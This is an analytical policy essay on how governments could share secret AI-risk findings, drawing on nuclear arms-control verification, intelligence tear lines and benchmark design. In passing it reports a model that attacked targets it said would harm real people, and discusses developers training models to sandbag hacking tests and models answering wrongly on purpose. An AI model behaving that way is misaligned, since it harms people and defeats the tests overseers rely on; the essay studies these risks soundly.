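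In October the government refused to release the framework, claiming it was classified. If it is, a developer that has read it may not be allowed to tell the British what it contains, and the institute would know only that it hadn't received a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, said the secret framework gave American allies "no comfort".

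Commerce's June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a license for any foreign person, which on its face included British government testers. A company that remembers those eighteen days will probably treat a White House request as close to an order, even under a voluntary framework that shouldn't be able to forbid anything. The British institute can't legally demand a model unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power. Even then, an American company might face a British demand and an American prohibition at the same time.

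### What Britain publishes

The British institute has kept a lot from the public since it began. In its 2024 description of its approach, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It planned to publish only some of its results and to limit the release of companies' proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security.

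The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows how much the institute can still publish within those limits. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. People with relevant PhDs scored about 38% on its private biology questions, and models passed that score in early 2024.

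The report gives mostly combined results and, by design, doesn't compare models or companies. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks. A foreign legislator could learn from it that the danger was growing fast, but a regulator couldn't use it to tell which company's product to examine.

Since then the AI Security Institute has published more about individual models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), released on December 1, 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Hacking tests usually contain a weakness planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none, and security reviewers had checked its design. Both OpenAI models still found a way in and solved the test. The institute said it had turned off their cyber safeguards for the test.

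It has also published an investigation of its own accident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reran the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often assumed, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. An agency that wanted to avoid embarrassment could have kept this secret as a security matter, and other institutes would then have had less warning that their own tests might go wrong in the same way.

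## Using secret knowledge in international agreements

Allies share secrets because they trust each other to protect them, but governments that negotiate limits on each other's weapons usually lack that trust. They still need secret expertise, which can help them choose a limit, persuade their own citizens that the limit is safe, and prove that someone has broken it. These uses require very different amounts of disclosure, as three cases from nuclear arms control show.

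### Setting a limit: Geneva, 1958

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva to work out how countries could detect secret nuclear tests. Their governments were considering a ban on testing. The scientists, known as the Conference of Experts, found explosions in the air and the oceans fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were much harder, because the shaking they cause can be mistaken for an earthquake.

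To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every distant station should record an upward movement first. In an earthquake, at least some stations should record a downward one. The Western scientists wanted clear signals from at least five stations, so identifying smaller explosions required a larger network. For one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT), the Western delegation calculated that the world needed about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed about 100. According to Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, the two sides settled on five kilotons and 160 to 170 land stations. Even then, as many as 100 unexplained events a year might need an inspection.

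Data from past tests helped the Soviet and Western scientists agree. The Soviets had used theory to estimate how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion. Three Western scientists spent a night analyzing more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter distances. The Soviets accepted the result with minor changes.

The underground estimates rested on far less evidence. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the only data came from one American explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, because a station in Alaska had recorded the test. New American tests that autumn then showed that the experts had been too optimistic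 about telling explosions from earthquakes. The Soviets, who thought Geneva had settled the technical questions, were unhappy to reopen them based on data that only the Americans had.

The US government responded by paying for better science through a program called Vela Uniform. The program began with $10 million in its first fiscal year and was soon spending about $66 million a year, according to Bates in *Vela Uniform*. Some of the money bought standard seismographs for other countries, and 75 stations had them by 1964. Earthquake researchers benefited greatly. But *Seismograph diplomacy*, a history of the network, notes that the Americans presented the network as basic research and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose to the host countries.

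The science improved too late for the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Better data in 1958 might not have produced a full ban, because how much risk of a missed test to accept was still a political decision. But the experts mostly needed to know what instruments could detect, and they needed to share very little about how to build a bomb. AI negotiators would need similar information about how reliably a test can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

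### Persuading the public: the satellites of 1978

By 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union had been photographing each other's missile sites from space for well over a decade. Their 1972 arms agreements protected "national technical means" of verification, which both sides understood to include satellites. But the existence of American photographic satellites was still classified, so U.S. officials could not mention them when Americans asked how the United States would detect Soviet cheating.

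This was awkward for President Carter, who was negotiating a second treaty on long-range weapons, SALT II. In August, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the chief arms negotiator, Paul Warnke, urged Carter to declassify the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. An internal CIA memo on the debate lists a more timid option, which was to wait some months and then "just casually start talking about the subject". Carter publicly acknowledged the satellite reconnaissance in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on October 1. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) collects documents that link the decision to winning support for arms limits.

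Carter gave away very little. Three days before the speech, the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, told its staff in a memo, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), that all other security rules still applied. The office's existence stayed secret until 1992. The Soviets learned nothing important from the speech, because they already knew about the satellites.

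It is hard to say how much the speech helped. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that Senator John Glenn, who broadly favored arms limits, would oppose SALT II unless convinced that the United States could verify it. Glenn worried about the loss of bases in Iran from which the CIA had monitored Soviet missile tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who as a young physicist had helped produce the 650-station estimate at Geneva, replied that no significant violation could escape detection, a claim the public had no way to check. Carter shelved the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the Senate never voted on it.

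Admitting that a capability exists therefore does little harm, but it may not answer the question people are asking. If the United States can detect large AI training runs abroad, a president could confirm it. Voters would learn more from the size of the smallest run it can detect, but publishing that figure would also help a government that wanted to cheat.

### Proving a violation: North Korea, 1993

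In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, a list of its nuclear material. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. IAEA director Hans Blix told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste did not match (IAEA 1993).

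The agency then had to find the missing waste. *North Korea’s Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019) reports that US intelligence gave the agency satellite pictures of what looked like camouflaged waste sites. Blix attributed the original tip only to "a third party". Two agency officials had already visited one building, which their hosts said had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that strongly suggested nuclear waste. Other pictures showed a likely waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

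In February 1993 the agency's staff showed the pictures to its Board of Governors in a closed session. A former official recalled, in an account published by PNNL, that the pictures were enough for the board to approve a special inspection. North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the board found the country in violation of its inspection agreement and sent the case to the Security Council.

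The pictures were persuasive partly because the agency had its own samples, which supported the same conclusion. The agency had also visited another suspected site and dropped it after deciding it wasn't nuclear. Pictures alone can mislead, especially when the government showing them has already made up its mind. Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite pictures as evidence of Iraqi chemical weapons that turned out not to exist.

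Despite the proof, North Korea never opened either site for the special inspections, as 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) recounts, and it went on to test six nuclear weapons.

### Why governments keep evidence of cheating to themselves

By sharing the pictures, the United States risked showing North Korea and others what its satellites could see. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this problem often leads governments to stay silent. A government faces the dilemma when disclosing its evidence would help punish a violator but would also let others adapt in ways that hurt the government. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* describes how, after Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian forces went back to the graves and scattered the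 evidence.

Removing the sensitive details from a claim based on secret knowledge often doesn't help, according to a draft chapter of the book. An investigator may need those details to confirm the claim, and without them other countries have only the word of a government with an interest in the outcome. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publicity would help stop the program, but they kept quiet.

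Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can keep secrets. It would receive the raw evidence, have its own experts check it, and publish only the conclusion. After the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential material, the United States gave it intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Carnegie and Carson also find that when the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. I'm cautious about crediting the better protection for these changes, since the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear program in 1991 also gave governments a strong reason to share more and the agency a reason to look harder.

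The body also depends on what governments choose to give it. A country can report its rivals' violations and stay silent about its friends'. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* reports that Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, both former IAEA employees, have criticized the agency for lacking a transparent process for handling information from governments. An accused country may also struggle to answer evidence it can't see. Even with better security, governments may sometimes hide violations to avoid weakening compliance. *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, an earlier article by Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicizing one country's cheating can make others less willing to obey the rules.

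Leaks may be the biggest obstacle to using secret AI knowledge in international agreements. An official at one international organization told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states to break into some of its systems. The members used the systems anyway, because most countries couldn't get in. That risk might be tolerable for trade data, but if the secret is a method of attacking power grids, the few states able to steal it are probably the ones its owner most wants to keep it from.

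### When monitoring reveals too much

A government also has to decide how much of its own activities to let others see. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit weapons.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret program succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Either way the cheating comes to light, so the total chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the state has no reason to cheat if

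(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

S is the value that the deal creates and that exposure would destroy, G is what the state would gain from having the new weapons instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 7, so the chance of exposure must be at least 0.7. That requires τ to be at least 0.625, which means inspectors would have to catch at least five in eight of the attempts that had not yet succeeded.

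τ also has an upper limit. If inspections good enough to reach 0.625 would reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack than keep the deal, no level of inspection works for both sides. In the model, the two states could always find a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military use.

The historical evidence fits this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had suspended the programs.

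In negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors at its most sensitive sites. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

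Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Other disputes also blocked agreements, so not all of that arming can be attributed to the trade-off. Domestic politics matters too. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

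### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

The missile sensor was a simple information barrier, meaning equipment or a procedure that lets an inspector confirm a fact without seeing the secret data behind it. Confirming that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead is harder, because any detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through each object into detectors that count them. Before the test, the host country secretly preloads each detector with some counts.

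Suppose a genuine warhead adds 620 counts at one position. The host preloads 380, so the detector reads 1,000. If the host substitutes a dummy that adds only 500, the detector reads 880 and the inspector knows something is wrong.

The inspector learns nothing about the 620, because both sides agreed beforehand that an honest test would read 1,000, and the inspector never sees the preload. A warhead that added 300 counts would come with a preload of 700, and one that added 900 would come with a preload of 100, so either test would read 1,000.

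A dishonest host could try preloading 500 to match the dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares two detectors and the inspector chooses at random which one goes with the template:

| Object | Preload | Counts added | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |
| Dummy | 380 | 500 | 880 |
| Dummy | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Genuine warhead | 500 | 620 | 1,120 |

A host who cheats by preloading each detector to match a particular object has a 50% chance that the inspector pairs them as the host hoped. If they repeat the test ten times with fresh preloads, the chance that the cheating goes undetected every time is 1 in 1,024.

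Counts vary a little from test to test. If the preload were always exactly 380, all the variation would come from the warhead's 620 counts, and the size of that variation would gradually reveal the 620. The host therefore has to add random variation to the preload, so that the readings vary just as they would if all 1,000 counts came from neutrons.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that used metal cubes in place of a warhead and confirmed key parts of the method. But if the host supplies a fake template and fake warheads that match it, every test will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes the same point about all methods that use templates.

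Inspectors also need to keep track of warheads between tests. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype in which a country hands over a coded version of its records that it can't later change. The country can then prove that the records obey the treaty without revealing sensitive details such as where each warhead is. The prototype has so far run only in simulation.

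### What an AI agreement would make the parties reveal

Suppose the United States and China wanted to agree that neither would allow the release of a model above a certain level of hacking ability. They would have to tell each other the limit, so Washington would have to either disclose the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 or negotiate a new one.

A limit on computing power would require less disclosure. A company with 20,000 advanced chips, each sustaining about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law. An inspector who knew the number of chips and how long they had worked on one job could estimate the total without seeing the model. But developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a fixed limit would allow steadily more capable models.

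To check a limit on a model's hacking ability, the parties would need tests that neither could rig. Each government could write secret questions and give the other a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the questions. To keep the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the inspector, a sealed computer that both sides had examined would test the model on the questions and report only whether the score was under the limit.

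Even this would use up some secrets, because each side would want to open a random sample of the other's questions afterward to check that they were fair, and nobody could safely reuse those questions. The parties would also have to limit the number of tests, because an inspector who could choose a new pass mark after each result could narrow a score down to about one part in a thousand with ten tests.

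The inspectors would then have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. The developer could give them a hash of the model's weights, and they could check it against copies running in data centers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar check for training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model as it developed, and inspectors could later have the developer repeat part of the training to see whether the results matched.

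*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls existing methods "nascent" and sets out six approaches that could back each other up, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful that countries could start sooner, because inspectors with enough physical access to data centers could often make up for missing technology. That is plausible, but Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments will resist this kind of access most. A large data center may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and perhaps intelligence work.

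### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The warhead method checks whether two objects are the same, so it can help confirm that a company is running the model it submitted, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A developer could also submit a model that it had trained to do badly on hacking tests. Warhead inspectors could reduce the similar risk of being given a dummy by choosing their template from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on a dummy for its defense. AI inspectors could choose a model that was serving customers, but the company might use its most capable model only internally.

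Deleting an AI model achieves little if someone has kept a copy, whereas dismantling a warhead removes it from the arsenal. An agreement could more easily control the chips that models run on, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the largest data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Chips are a bit like the warships of the 1920s in this respect, but they are much easier to smuggle, and a government could spread them over many sites.

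Finding a data center doesn't show what it is used for. The same chips can train a medical model one week and a hacking model the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and the technology is widespread in both sectors. AI seems to fit both conditions. Inspectors might need to look closely at ordinary commercial work to rule out a violation, which would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

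A model's hacking ability is also less stable than the energy of an explosion, because it depends on the tools and instructions people give the model. A model could pass its test in March and exceed the limit in June because someone had written better software around it, even though its weights, and therefore its hash, hadn't changed. Inspectors would have to keep retesting models already in use, with new secret questions each time.

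## Summaries, indicator lists and scores that leave the secrets out

Legislators, judges and allied officials could often use part of a secret AI finding if the agency that holds it wrote a version without the secrets. The agency could write an unclassified summary or move the secrets into a classified annex. It could also turn the finding into a list of warning signs, publish safer test questions on related subjects, or keep a test secret and release only the scores. Readers don't need a clearance for any of these versions, but they have to take something on trust each time.

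### Tear lines

A tear line is the part of an intelligence report that can be detached and shared. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, requires a tear line to give the substance of the original report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and to keep its facts and judgments consistent with the original. The directive was still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list in 2026.

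Agencies normally have seven days to answer a routine request for a tear line, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Requesters can suggest wording to suit a particular reader. The agency must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. Most threat reports with an originator-control marking must come with a tear line, which recipients can pass on without asking the originator for consent.

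The directive has large exceptions, though. An agency may leave out any sensitive compartmented information, which could include an entire NSA hacking test. The directive also applies only to intelligence agencies, so it doesn't bind the Commerce Department's testing center.

Here is how an official might divide an invented six-sentence memo on the chemistry test from earlier sections:

| Sentence in the secret memo | Public version | Reason |
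|---|---|---|
| In October we tested Model A with its safeguards off. | Release | The conditions reveal no chemistry. The developer might object if it hasn't announced the model. |
| Thirty chemistry graduates planned one stage of weapons work with the model and the internet, and thirty with only the internet. | Release, without naming the stage | Readers need to know about the comparison group. |
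| Twelve of the first group and three of the second produced a workable plan. | Release | The totals confirm no single answer. |
| The model helped mainly by correcting one common error. (The memo names the error.) | Withhold | A weapon maker would learn which error to avoid. |
| An intelligence source reports that a foreign group is stuck on the same error. | Withhold | It could expose the source and help the group. |
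| One of our four graders thinks most of the twelve plans would fail in a real laboratory. | Release | It reveals a disagreement but no technique. |

The public version is still useful. A statistician without a clearance could work out that the model raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, and that with such small groups the true figure might be from about 10 to 50. But the two withheld sentences contain the best reasons to worry, so readers may be less alarmed than the testers are. The last sentence is probably the most at risk of being cut, because an official who wants a clear message might remove it even though nothing in it is secret.

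### Secret annexes

An agency can also write a complete public report and put the secrets in an annex for cleared readers. Five senators requested this format in August for answers about the Anthropic directive. The public part is usually easier to follow than a secret report with passages blacked out, but the blacked-out passages show readers where the gaps are. Someone who reads only the public part may not know whether the annex supports or undermines the public conclusions. The agency could help by publishing the annex's section titles and lengths.

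Members of Congress can read both the public and the secret parts of a report and complain if they don't match. In 2006 the Senate Intelligence Committee released two reports on prewar intelligence about Iraq, of 211 and 151 pages, with passages removed. Senator Carl Levin said the public was "entitled to the full picture", and Senator Wyden planned to ask an advisory board whether officials had declassified the reports properly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Intelligence Reports Are Overclassified, Senators Say*. Senators can tell the public in this way that something important is missing, but they can't say what it is.

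### The nuclear classifier

People can use an indicator list to know what to look for without learning what the testers found. The main AI example is the list the NNSA gave Anthropic after a year of red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. It contains signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's team. That level did not necessarily allow public release.

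Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Testing was difficult because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The two then refined the system and repeated the process.

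The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must have been harmful, since the missed prompts made up 5.2% of the harmful ones and 3.8% of the total. If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of 219 harmful ones.

Eighty-one tries are too few to rule out false alarms, because a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. Even a low rate matters because most real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 999 harmless ones, so about 9% of its flags would be correct.

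When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real Claude traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. Another tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic but doesn't give its rates of missed cases or false alarms on that traffic.

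Journalists can easily confuse the two kinds of error. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful. Axios later corrected the article to say that the mislabeled conversations were harmful ones labeled harmless. Readers of the first version might have worried that the classifier was blocking physics students, when it was actually missing dangerous questions.

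Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. In Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025), an article for Wired, she called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This seems too strong, because a model might be able to piece together a lot without secret documents, as Phillips and Morland did. But Khlaaf is right that the public can't tell how much help Claude could give without the classifier, because the NNSA's findings on that are secret.

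Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have published the list or the prompts, so outsiders can't check whether the indicators are good. Anthropic can't fully check either. If the NNSA left out a warning sign because it was secret, the classifier would probably miss it. The tests might not reveal the problem, because the prompts were based on the NNSA's examples.

The list gave Anthropic something it could act on, and the company said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But the list is of little use to a legislator because it describes worrying conversations without showing how much uplift a model provides.

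### Proxy questions

Researchers who can't see the government's questions can write less dangerous ones on related subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the best-known set in *The WMDP Benchmark* (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). They spent more than $200,000 on 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material and anything under export controls.

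Li and colleagues' questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of something dangerous. In biology, they test knowledge that falls between what they consider harmless, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell, and what they consider too dangerous to include, such as a recipe for smallpox. One topic in this middle range is reverse genetics, the methods for rebuilding a virus from its genetic code.

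A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly on the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon, but one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a similar warning with its chemistry results and adds that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation.

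Low scores are now rare. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four downloadable models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions and between 65% and 77% on the chemistry questions, where guessing would score 25%. The two best models in biology scored 86.4% and 86.3%, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. A legislator could conclude that these two models know a lot of relevant biology, but not that one is more dangerous than the other or that either could help someone make a weapon.

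Anyone can use a public set of questions like this one, or the newer DualChem questions, to repeat someone else's test. But developers can train on the questions, as with any public test. They can also use this set to remove knowledge from a model, one of the purposes Li and colleagues intended. If a developer removed only the knowledge the questions cover, the drop in the model's score would overstate the reduction in danger.

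### Services that return only a score

If test questions are too sensitive to publish, a trusted body can keep them and run the models itself. NIST (2026) launched such a service in July. Organizations submit datasets that nobody else can see, and developers submit models. NIST plans to publish each model's name, task, scores and margins of error. The service started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. It also plans to make the service secure enough for controlled unclassified information, but so far not for classified information.

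A secret version of the test could run on the NNSA's classified cloud and release only one score per model, much as arms inspectors use information barriers to get a result without seeing the classified data. Developers couldn't train models on the questions, and the public could compare the scores. But a developer whose model scored badly wouldn't know what to fix, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions were any good.

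Even a single test score can reveal the correct answers if people can request it often enough. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out that someone could change one answer, resubmit, and see whether the total changed. If a test had 100 questions with four possible answers each, an attacker who had the questions could find every correct answer in at most 201 submissions, starting with one full set of answers and then making at most two changes per question. The operator could prevent this by limiting submissions, rounding the scores, or accepting only models instead of answers and keeping the questions hidden.

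Bricman proposes a different system that needs no central operator. Experts publish the questions along with a hash of each answer, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. A developer hashes its model's answer and checks whether the two hashes match, so the developer learns the correct answer only if the model already had it. The answers must be precise, such as the standard name of a chemical, because the slightest difference in wording produces a completely different hash. They must also be hard to guess, since an attacker could find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both options.

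Bricman suggests slowing down guessing with a hash that takes an ordinary computer about a minute to calculate on one processor core. Working through a list of 10,000 chemical names would then take about a week. But a fairly capable model might narrow the list to 100 likely names, which would take less than two hours to check. The protection therefore gets weaker as models improve. Because the questions are public, a set of them could also show an attacker what experts consider important. The system also does not catch a model that deliberately answers wrongly.

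### How a summary misled the public in 2002

A written summary can mislead people even if every secret in it is handled properly. On October 1, 2002, American intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Three days later the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper on the same subject, partly to meet requests from Congress for a public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two:

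| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | "We judge" that it is active and mostly larger than before the Gulf War | The same claim, as a fact |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| High-strength aluminum tubes | Most agencies suspect a nuclear purpose, but the Energy Department thinks this unlikely | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
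| Small unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" believe they are probably for biological weapons |
| Biological attack on the United States | If the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Possible, with no conditions given |

The two agencies that disagreed were widely regarded as the leading experts on the subjects they disputed. The Energy Department has the government's nuclear specialists, and Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for technical analysis of unmanned aircraft. Readers of the white paper couldn't have known that either had dissented. The word "most" was also misleading about the tubes. The four agencies that analyzed intelligence from every type of source were evenly split, and the majority came from counting two agencies that mainly collected intelligence.

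The officials gave ordinary reasons for these changes. The official in charge of the white paper told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know which agency's name would be on the paper. He thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that the contents were assessments. But a 1998 white paper on Iraq used "we" only once and still expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently".

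Officials left out the names of the dissenting agencies because if Iraq learned that some American experts thought the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. This is a serious argument, but the paper already said that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so leaving out the Energy Department's name mainly hid how strong the dissent was.

Staff began working on the white paper in May 2002, after a White House meeting, but members of Congress didn't ask for the classified estimate until September. Prados cites a July draft of the paper in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. Officials had begun the paper for another purpose and later inserted shortened judgments from the estimate.

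Even an accurate summary would have been wrong, because Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of these weapons. Analysts had already dropped some of the estimate's doubts when they condensed the full text into key judgments. One CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the flat statement that Baghdad had such weapons should have included a caveat. Officials then dropped more doubts when they prepared the public version. The tear-line directive now requires summaries to match the original's judgments, but it doesn't require national estimates to have tear lines.

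Changing a verb can matter as much as leaving out a caveat. Senator Warner said that Mythos "broke into" classified systems, and the NSA declined to comment. According to WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA could have cleared this up in one unclassified sentence without naming any systems.

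### What a bare verdict is worth

An agency could avoid wording problems by publishing only a verdict, such as "this model gives serious uplift". How much people should believe the verdict depends on how often the test behind it is wrong.

If 20 of every 100 new models gave serious uplift, a good test that detected 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 16 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones. A flagged model would then have a 67% chance of being dangerous. A poorer test that detected 60% and wrongly flagged 30% would flag 12 dangerous models and 24 harmless ones, so a model it flagged would have only a 33% chance of being dangerous.

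The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

chance that a flagged model is dangerous = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of models that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The verdict should raise a reader's estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 67% if it came from the good test, but should leave the reader thinking the model is probably harmless if it came from the poorer one. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell which test was used, and may reasonably ignore it.

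People also draw conclusions when an agency publishes nothing. If it always publishes positive results from the good test, silence about a tested model means that the model passed. Of the 76 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 5%. If the agency publishes only half of its positive results, chosen at random, the unreported models also include 12 flagged ones, 8 of them dangerous. That makes 12 dangerous models out of 88, or about 14%. If the agency never publishes, people learn nothing from its silence, and the chance that a tested model is dangerous stays at 20%.

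The agency's choice of which results to withhold is unlikely to be random. The most convincing results may also be the most sensitive, because they include a working method. In the worst case, all 12 unpublished results would be correct. The public would then see 12 warnings, 8 of them false alarms, and about 18% of the models the agency had said nothing about would be dangerous. People might start to distrust the test because the agency had withheld the results that showed it working.

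Politics could have a similar effect. The Commerce center's reports since June have focused on Chinese models, so readers can't treat its silence about an American model as a sign that the model is safe.

### What a public summary should include

For the invented chemistry test, an agency could publish something like this:

> In October we tested Model A with its safeguards off. Of 30 chemistry graduates who used it, 12 produced a workable plan for one stage of weapons work, compared with 3 of 30 who had only the internet. One of our four graders thinks most of the 12 plans would fail in a laboratory. In trials on models whose abilities we already knew, our method detected 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. We have withheld the name of the stage, what help the model gave and an intelligence report. Together, these make us more concerned. We publish a statement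 like this within 60 days of every test, whatever the result.

The summary describes enough of the method for outsiders to criticize it. A chemist might object that the graduates only wrote plans, and a statistician might object that the groups were small.

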